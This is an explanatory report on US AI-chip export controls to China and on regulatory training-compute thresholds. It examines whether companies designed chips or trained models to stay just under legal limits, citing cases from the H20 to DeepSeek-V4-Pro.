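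Nvidia clearly redesigned the chips because of the rule, since it kept selling the faster versions elsewhere and had no other commercial reason to slow the links. When the Bureau revised the rule a year later, it wrote that some chips outside the first limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That suggests a leakage rate close to 100%, though this is an agency's judgement in support of a stricter rule, not a measurement.

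### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-link test. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a data-centre chip. This ended sales of the A800 and H800.

The Bureau also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to equal a restricted one. It therefore added a limit on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Below that was a second tier, in which the seller had to notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for a possible objection. A chip fell into this tier in either of two ways:

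- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just 1.3% below the first of these limits. A limit on density favours large chips with little processing power for their size. The H20 used about as much silicon as the H100, 814 square millimetres, with much of the processing power disabled, which gave it a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. It therefore fell outside both tiers.

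The new rule dropped the limit on links between chips and did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory. The H20 therefore had links as fast as the H100's, and its memory was faster.

| Chip | Processing (TPP) | Links (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | restricted from October 2022 |
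| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | allowed without a licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

Training is mostly arithmetic, and it takes almost seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100. But the H20 is faster at inference for a single user. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, this takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.9 on an H100, while the arithmetic for each token takes the H20 only about half a millisecond.

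An operator with many users can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user, so arithmetic speed matters more. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users, and with 300 or more it produces nearly seven times as many tokens. The calculation assumes that both chips reach their specified speeds and ignores the memory each conversation needs; including it would favour the H20. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute in training but a good one for some kinds of inference, so no single leakage rate covers both uses.

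### Limits on memory, then licences

In December 2024 the Bureau restricted the fast memory used in AI chips when sold separately, but not chips like the H20 that already contained it. The government closed that gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers* gives the new limit on memory bandwidth as 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX6000D, had a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, about 0.1% below the limit. Nuclear tests clustered under the 150-kiloton limit, but their designers could not get that close to it.

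The RTX6000D complied with the export limits but sold badly at first. Buyers told Reuters that it cost too much for what it did, and that the RTX5090, a faster but banned card, was available on the grey market for less than half the price.

The Chinese government was also discouraging purchases. Washington reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, but Beijing then told companies to stop buying the chip, which left about 700,000 idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In September, Beijing ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

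President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with the H100's processing power and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering licence applications case by case for chips with TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of the company's sales for use in the United States, the chips had to pass independent tests there, and they were subject to a 25% tariff on the way to China.

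AMD's MI325X chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and was already on sale when the Bureau chose the limit of 21,000, so the government apparently fitted the limit to the chip. A product just under a threshold is therefore evidence of displacement only if the threshold came first, as it did for the H20 and the RTX6000D.

### The position in late 2026

Few H200s reached Chinese companies because Beijing withheld import approval. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stored chips have as much processing power as four million H20s. Later that month, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The company did not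 explain why it stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese buyers changed their minds about weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card performs about as well as the RTX6000D, which buyers had found too expensive a year earlier. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* attributes the change to a shortage of computing power and fading hopes of better chips. Nvidia reportedly warned that it might deliver only 5% to 10% of the orders, starting in early 2027.

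Chinese chips are the other legal substitute. Huawei has gained market share, and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips had fallen from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Both the American controls and Beijing encouraged this shift, and Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022. Chinese manufacturers have generally struggled to match the leading American chips, partly because other US rules keep them from getting the best manufacturing equipment.

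Some companies got around the controls without changing their methods. They evaded the controls by using banned chips smuggled into China, or relocated their computing by renting the chips in third countries. The Bureau had once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. A rule released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). About 760 H200s have that much processing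 power.

### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best-known evidence that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient comes from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a leading model on 2,048 H800 chips. The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

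V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly similar ability, five months earlier. Meta trained it on unrestricted H100s with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much. The company with the restricted chips was far more efficient on this comparison, but the comparison does not show how efficient American developers could be, because Meta had deliberately chosen a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token.

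DeepSeek's engineering choices are better evidence, because the H800 differed from the H100 mainly in having slower links between chips. Choices that reduce traffic over those links could be a response to the export rule. Reducing arithmetic doesn't make up for anything the H800 lost, though it might be a response to having too few chips.

Developers commonly split each model layer's arithmetic among the chips in a server, which must then exchange results at every layer. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that they avoided this method during training because of the H800's limited links between chips. This is the clearest case of a design choice made in response to the 2022 rule.

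DeepSeek also wrote a schedule that transfers data for one batch while calculating another, because the transfers would otherwise have taken about as long as the calculations. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15%) to manage the traffic. Much of this traffic went between servers, over a network that H100 clusters also use. DeepSeek limited traffic on the same network by sending each token to at most four servers. These methods would have been useful even without export controls.

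DeepSeek saved the most computing time by using a mixture of experts, which reduces the arithmetic per token, and by doing much of the remaining arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its slower links do not explain either choice.

### Would DeepSeek have been as efficient anyway?

Every developer gains from needing less computation, whether or not it can buy more chips. Researchers at Google had built very large mixture-of-experts models by 2020, before the controls. OpenAI, with full access to Nvidia's chips, reported training its open model gpt-oss-120b in 2.1 million H100-hours in 2025, fewer than DeepSeek's V3 had needed. OpenAI could by then learn from DeepSeek's published methods, which complicates the comparison, but the example still shows that an unrestricted developer had reasons to make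 similar choices.

Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. He wrote that it came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, though not the tiny fraction people had suggested. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, and Anthropic does not publish figures that would let outsiders check the comparison. He is still right that V3 should be compared with the most efficient American model of the time rather than the most expensive one.

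DeepSeek's access to chips also weakens the story. High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek acknowledged in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper that it had used A100s in preparatory experiments for its R1 model. The H800s were legal to buy until late 2023. V3 therefore shows what a skilled company with a stock of older chips could do under the weak first rule, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the stricter rules that followed. The Bureau had expected stockpiling. It defended the immediate start of the 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

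Chinese developers still want more chips, even as they make their models more efficient. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation, and that the company planned to use more. Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Company leaders have reasons to blame a shortage for being behind, but the remark about V3.2 appears in a technical report and identifies a specific weakness.

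The controls probably led DeepSeek to do some of its work on communication between chips, and may have made efficiency more urgent in general. The evidence does not show that they caused most of DeepSeek's savings.

### Do the controls still cost capability?

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its index of AI capabilities by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months, and an American model had held the top position throughout.

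The gap is an upper limit on how far the controls have set China back only if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up. They might have pulled ahead, or trailed for reasons unrelated to chips. The controls could also have set China back by more than the gap if Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models. An index of models also does not measure how many people a company can serve, which is where Lin's team felt the shortage.

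Efficiency progress helps a follower, but not by much over seven months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. A developer that matches a model seven months later would therefore still need

2^(−7/8) ≈ 55%

of the original computation. At a gap of fourteen months it would need about 30%. A Chinese developer with much less computation than that must be more efficient than the trend, have access to other chips, or learn from the American models directly.

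Prices show that chips remain scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. China's import limits explain much of that increase, since the United States had by then approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars Nvidia from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Blackwell chips are also faster, so the American ban accounts for only part of the price difference.

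The limit on rented computing will not stop Chinese companies from training models as large as V3. About 760 H200s, the most a data centre can provide without a licence, could supply V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months if they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s. But training a model with ten times V3's computation would take the same chips more than four years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

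## Training-compute thresholds and the ways to stay under them

Export controls limit which chips a developer can buy. Several AI laws instead impose duties once the number of operations a developer uses to train a model passes a threshold. That number can be a loose guide to the model's ability. DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B perform similarly, but only Llama's training exceeded the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

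A developer can stay under a threshold and still gain some of the capability that more training would have brought. It can keep training an existing model, use a stronger model to train a new one, enlarge a small model instead of training a large one from scratch, or run the finished model for longer on each answer. How well these methods would work doesn't show whether developers have used them because of the laws.

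### Why laws count training compute

Heim and Koessler explain the reasoning behind these laws in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A language model's "loss", its average error in predicting text, falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. A model with a lower loss tends to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. The links from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk are all inexact, so they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

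Training compute has practical advantages over better measures. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in computing and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels also spare small firms. They want thresholds used as a first filter, followed by closer testing to determine what precautions a model needs.

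The European Commission suggests two ways to calculate the total. Developers can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve, or they can work from the model's design and the amount of training data, as in the estimate for V3. The result has to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith after using 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so 8-bit arithmetic like DeepSeek's speeds up training without lowering the count.

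### The thresholds in force or pending

| Law | Threshold | What it counts | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | All computation that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data | Notice to the Commission, model testing, reduction of "systemic" risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Public transparency reports; a published safety framework if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million |
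| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Training operations | A published safety plan and incident reports from large developers |

Developers may train models above any of these thresholds. In Europe, a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as "general-purpose", which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be among the most advanced, which carry heavier duties. Its developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can impose the heavier duties on a model below the threshold.

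President Biden's executive order on AI, since repealed, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same threshold. At the end of that year, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and no known model exceeded 10²⁶ (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

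### The case that compute is hard to get around

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is harder to manipulate than other measures. A developer might lower its model's score on a benchmark without much changing what the model can do. But with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model. Better methods reduce the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

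The argument is sound for a fixed method, but a developer can change its method to stay under a threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth five to twenty times as much training compute. They would still count only the main run, known as pre-training. They write that scaling laws describe only pre-training and that later training usually adds only about 1% more compute. If later training counted, each of the many companies that repeatedly adapt the same model would also have to recount.

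The second of those points is now out of date. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4 in 2025. A rule that counted only pre-training would have left out about half the total.

Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should test the capabilities of the improved model. But a regulator that uses a compute threshold as a filter tests only the models above it. If later improvements are equivalent to multiplying training compute by five to twenty, a pre-training threshold would have to be between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to cover every model that could be improved to match an unimproved model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

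### Four substitutes and their exchange rates

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much four techniques could reduce training compute. The table lists their figures beside the counting rules that the European Commission published in July 2025.

| Technique | Training compute saved | European counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Little on general ability, but a law may not count it | Counts in full for the original developer; another company takes on duties if it adds more than a third |
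| Learning from another model | Up to about 10 times | Leaves out the other model's training; counts the private data it generates |
| Enlarging a smaller model | 20% to 76% | Counts the smaller model's training |
| More inference compute | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times as much inference | Leaves it out |

Pistillo and Villalobos caution that they took these figures from experiments with other purposes.

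### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually to suit it to a task or make it follow instructions. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. If a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP didn't count fine-tuning compute, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then train it on general text with another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and call that fine-tuning. The total would be 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

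Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which fine-tuning becomes disguised training. Loss varies by about 1% at random, so they took a 2% reduction as the smallest reliable sign of new general capability. In the scaling law they used, loss falls with the 0.15 power of compute, so total compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

This is 14.4% more than the original training, and they would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Uncounted fine-tuning could then take a developer at most about 15% over the threshold. But average loss is a poor guide to particular skills, and they mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

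The two-stage plan fails under the European rules. Once the main training run starts, the Commission treats everything the original developer does, or others do on its behalf, as work on the same model and adds up the compute.

An independent company that modifies the model takes on its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold.

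If the modifying company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, it can use a fixed amount instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu puts this amount at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models.

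By itself, the one-third rule leaves a modest gap. If one company trains a model with just under 10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it with just under a third of that, the resulting model has used about 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company has exceeded its own threshold. The rule spares the many small firms that adapt open models. By the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

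### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model trains on text or answers produced by a "teacher" model. The student gains some of the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating it. The teacher may be below the threshold, or a company could train one far above it, keep it in-house, and release only the student.

The tenfold saving is an upper estimate and probably too high for a student that has to match its teacher. It rests partly on cases like Orca, a small language model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but a smaller model isn't necessarily as capable. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The strongest support for a tenfold saving comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent with several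 expert teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps and eventually beat it by 42%. Those teachers specialized in particular tasks, so the result may not carry over to general language models.

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that the AI Act did not address such reuse. The Commission has since done so, largely in the developer's favour. Developers need not count the teacher's training, but they do have to count the operations the teacher uses to write private training data. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third as many as training does. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens:

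2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

Generating a trillion tokens with the teacher model uses 4% of the compute allowed under the European threshold. Discarded data also counts, so if the developer keeps only one token in ten, a final set of a trillion tokens uses 40%. The teacher's own training might have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, but none of that counts toward the student model's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose to impose the duties on any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, however little compute the student needed. Applied literally, this would cover a tiny model for a phone. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed that problem by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

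A second proposal would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in Europe. Fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model that large by the end of 2024, few enough for a regulator to handle. But if distillation cuts the compute needed by only a factor of 2.5, the change would put distilled models under stricter rules than equally capable ordinary ones.

### Model expansion

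A developer can also copy a trained model's parameters into part of a larger model, which then learns faster because it is already partly trained. The highest estimated saving in training compute, 76%, comes from a small image model. The same method saved 39% on BERT-Base and 60% on a small GPT model. Both language models are tiny by current standards, and savings on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could be quite different.

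If the estimates held at that size, a developer that stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP could match a model trained from scratch with between 1.25 × 10²⁵ and 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European rules require the developer to count the smaller model's training compute toward the total, so it cannot leave out a large first stage. But this does not remove the saving: in one experiment, training the small model took only 1% of the total compute, and the enlarged model needed about half as much compute as one trained from scratch.

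Pistillo and Villalobos suggest European thresholds of 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models. A regulator would then have to find out how each model was made, so a compute threshold would lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive. Expansion is also hard to distinguish from ordinary efficiency progress, because developers would want a technique that halves their costs even without a law.

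### More computation per answer

A model can use extra inference compute to write out a long chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and submit the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and programming, increasing inference compute by five to six orders of magnitude can replace at most three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. In one programming experiment, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did. Choosing the best attempt requires a way to recognise it. Programmers can run tests, but many other tasks have no such check.

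In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates from published test results that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

His own figures give a lower rate. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300:

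log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) = 1.16

This is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 14 times as many tokens. But each token takes more compute on a larger model. If a model trained with ten times the compute has √10 (about 3.2) times as many parameters, the smaller model needs only about 4.5 times as much inference compute to match it. The assumption about size is rough, since developers choose model size for many reasons, but it shows how much the rate depends on whether tokens or operations are counted.

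Ruiloba Portilla also found limits to substituting inference for training. Scores level off as models use more tokens, and models with more training score higher at every token budget. He compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released together. The larger one had about nine times the training compute. It gained about five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. Across the tests, the larger model's advantage was generally greatest on hard tasks, so inference is probably a poor substitute for training when a task is already difficult for the smaller model.

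This seems to contradict the finding that inference compute helps most in mathematics and programming. Much of the evidence for that finding comes from repeated attempts, which Ruiloba Portilla did not study. He also had little data, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

The point at which scores level off has also been moving. He found that newer models generally benefit from more tokens than older ones did, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

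### When the saving runs out

A developer pays for training once, but for inference every time someone asks a question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, gives rough figures of a trillion parameters and a thousand tokens per answer for a model at the level of GPT-4, so each answer takes about 10¹⁵ operations.

Suppose a developer cuts training from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, which saves 9 × 10²⁴, and restores the lost capability by spending 25 times as much on each answer. Each answer now takes an extra 24 × 10¹⁵ operations, so the saving is gone after

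(9 × 10²⁴) / (24 × 10¹⁵) = 375 million answers

A service that gives 10 million answers a day would reach that number in little more than five weeks. The result depends on the exchange rate:

| Compute per answer, compared with before | Basis | Answers until the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | GPQA tokens, adjusted for model size | 2.5 billion |
| 14.4 times | GPQA tokens alone | 670 million |
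| 25 times | 1.4 orders of magnitude | 375 million |
| 100 times | 2 orders of magnitude | 91 million |

Ord roughly estimates that the computation used to produce answers exceeds that used for pre-training after about 10 billion answers, and he believes leading commercial systems usually pass that point. Even the most favourable row in the table reaches its limit well before 10 billion answers.

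Avoiding the legal duties also saves the developer money. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the extra computation in the 25-times case costs about 1.7 cents per answer. Each million dollars saved on compliance therefore covers this extra computation for about 60 million answers, a number that a popular service would reach quickly.

Ordinary business incentives favour the opposite exchange, in which developers use more training compute to reduce the compute needed to run the model, even though the thresholds count only the former. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than would minimise training compute, which makes each answer cheaper.

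Using less compute for training and more for each answer suits someone who needs a few valuable answers and doesn't have to serve millions of customers. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons. A thousand answers at 100,000 times the normal compute would take 10²³ operations in total, about 1% of what the developer saved on training. The method works only if scores don't level off long before compute per answer reaches that multiple.

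### Can a law count inference?

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total. This conversion could easily go wrong. Their own worked example treats a rise from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ operations as three orders of magnitude, when it is four. Even with correct arithmetic, the same model could be below the threshold in one service and above it in another. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues against counting inference because current thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would have to identify dangerous uses.

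He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that developers have trained to make good use of long inference. This would keep the test tied to the model but would lead to disputes over which models qualify. Europe's code of practice on general-purpose AI already makes developers account for inference compute, but only for models that the strictest rules cover.

### Inference that produces training data

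Ord's second route uses extra inference during development instead of after release. A developer lets a model compute for a long time, keeps the best results, and trains a new model to produce results of that quality directly. It can then repeat the process with the new model. The developer doesn't have to repeat the extra inference for each answer it later serves.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the standard example. The system played Go against itself, looking ahead with a search that called its neural network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game, and repeated this after every 25,000 games. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. The network alone, without search, reached 3,055, about the level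 of a human professional.

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which most uses of language models lack. A developer can check a proof or run a program, but an essay is harder to judge. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the full cycle successfully on language models, and that this should make people doubt the cycle's usefulness.

Ruiloba Portilla considers this route a more serious challenge to thresholds than extra inference after release, though his evidence is indirect. The cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. His other calculations gave factors from 27 to 32,000, so the figure is very uncertain. Cheaper inference makes training data cheaper to generate, but it isn't evidence that repeated cycles keep improving a model.

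This route has a disadvantage for a developer trying to stay under the European threshold, because the operations that generate private data count as training compute. Ord agrees that heavy use of it would push a model over the threshold. The European Commission leaves out generated data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing the data, but its competitors could then train on it too. California's list of what counts does not mention generating data.

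### Company size and capability as alternatives

California's revenue test reserves the heaviest duties for large companies. It does not stop any of the substitutes, because those duties apply only if the company also exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Under a rule based on the company alone, a large developer would have the same duties whatever its models' training compute, so it would gain nothing by keeping that compute below a threshold. Ord thinks such "entity-based" rules may deserve support, but they would miss a small company with an unusually efficient model.

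The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power covers all four substitutes because it does not depend on how the developer made the model. Ord notes that California's law does not allow regulators to make a similar change.

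Staying below the threshold can still delay a European developer's duties. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training begins, and its duties start when the model meets the threshold. For a model below the threshold, the Commission must first learn how capable the model is, and the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision.

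## Have compute thresholds changed how developers train?

A developer that wants to avoid Europe's heavier duties can keep its training below 10²⁵ FLOP and recover some of the lost capability through distillation or more computation per answer. Little evidence so far suggests that any developer has done this because of the law, but the public data are too limited to rule it out. The best-known fall in training compute, from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5, has other explanations.

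### How economists detect a response to a threshold

To test whether people are avoiding a threshold, economists first count cases by size on both sides of it. They fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, where the rule should not affect anyone's choice, and extend it across the threshold to estimate how many cases there would be nearby without the rule. If people reduce the size of their cases to avoid the rule, the real count will be higher than the curve just below the threshold and lower just above it. The excess below should be about the same size as the shortfall above, because the missing cases have moved below the threshold.

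Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must, for example, set up a works council. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect in a 2016 paper, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. More than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. Small firms are more common than large ones, so some difference is normal. If the number of firms falls with the square of their size, the expected ratio is

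(50/49)² = 1.04

so firms with 49 employees should outnumber those with 50 by only 4%. The ratio does not show how many firms stayed small, because both the excess at 49 and the shortage at 50 increase it. That is why the method needs a curve fitted to firms of other sizes. From the whole distribution, the three economists estimated that the laws cost employers as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

The French data cover a very large number of firms, but some of the excess may still come from firms that reported 49 employees and had more. There are far fewer AI models, and their compute is measured much less accurately.

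### Models around the thresholds

In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for every publicly known model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and found 33. It had compute estimates for 25 of them.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 2 |
| No figure, but probably above 10²⁵ | 8 |

The first two rows each cover a doubling of compute and contain about the same number of models. If the 10²⁵ threshold had strongly deterred developers, the first row would contain fewer. Six of its nine models used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a modest cut in compute would have taken them below the threshold. But developers trained these models before Europe's duties began in August 2025. The table therefore shows roughly what the distribution looks like without the rule, although European lawmakers had agreed on the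 threshold at the end of 2023.

The list can't show an excess of models below 10²⁵ FLOP, because Epoch AI was looking for models above that threshold. It found another 22 that were probably below the threshold but might be above it. Another Epoch AI table, from August 2026, covers models of all sizes and includes at least eight with estimates between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Five date from 2024, and the other three are Chinese models from 2026.

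DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, comes closest to the European threshold, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% below it. Nvidia's H20 chip was similarly close to an American export limit, which clearly determined its design. The evidence that the threshold shaped DeepSeek's model is much weaker. The figure is an outside estimate that Epoch AI labels "Likely", meaning accurate within a factor of ten, so the true figure could be from about 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek also had few chips and had announced in December 2025 that it planned to use more computation. V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3, so the company was increasing its computation towards the threshold rather than cutting back to reach it.

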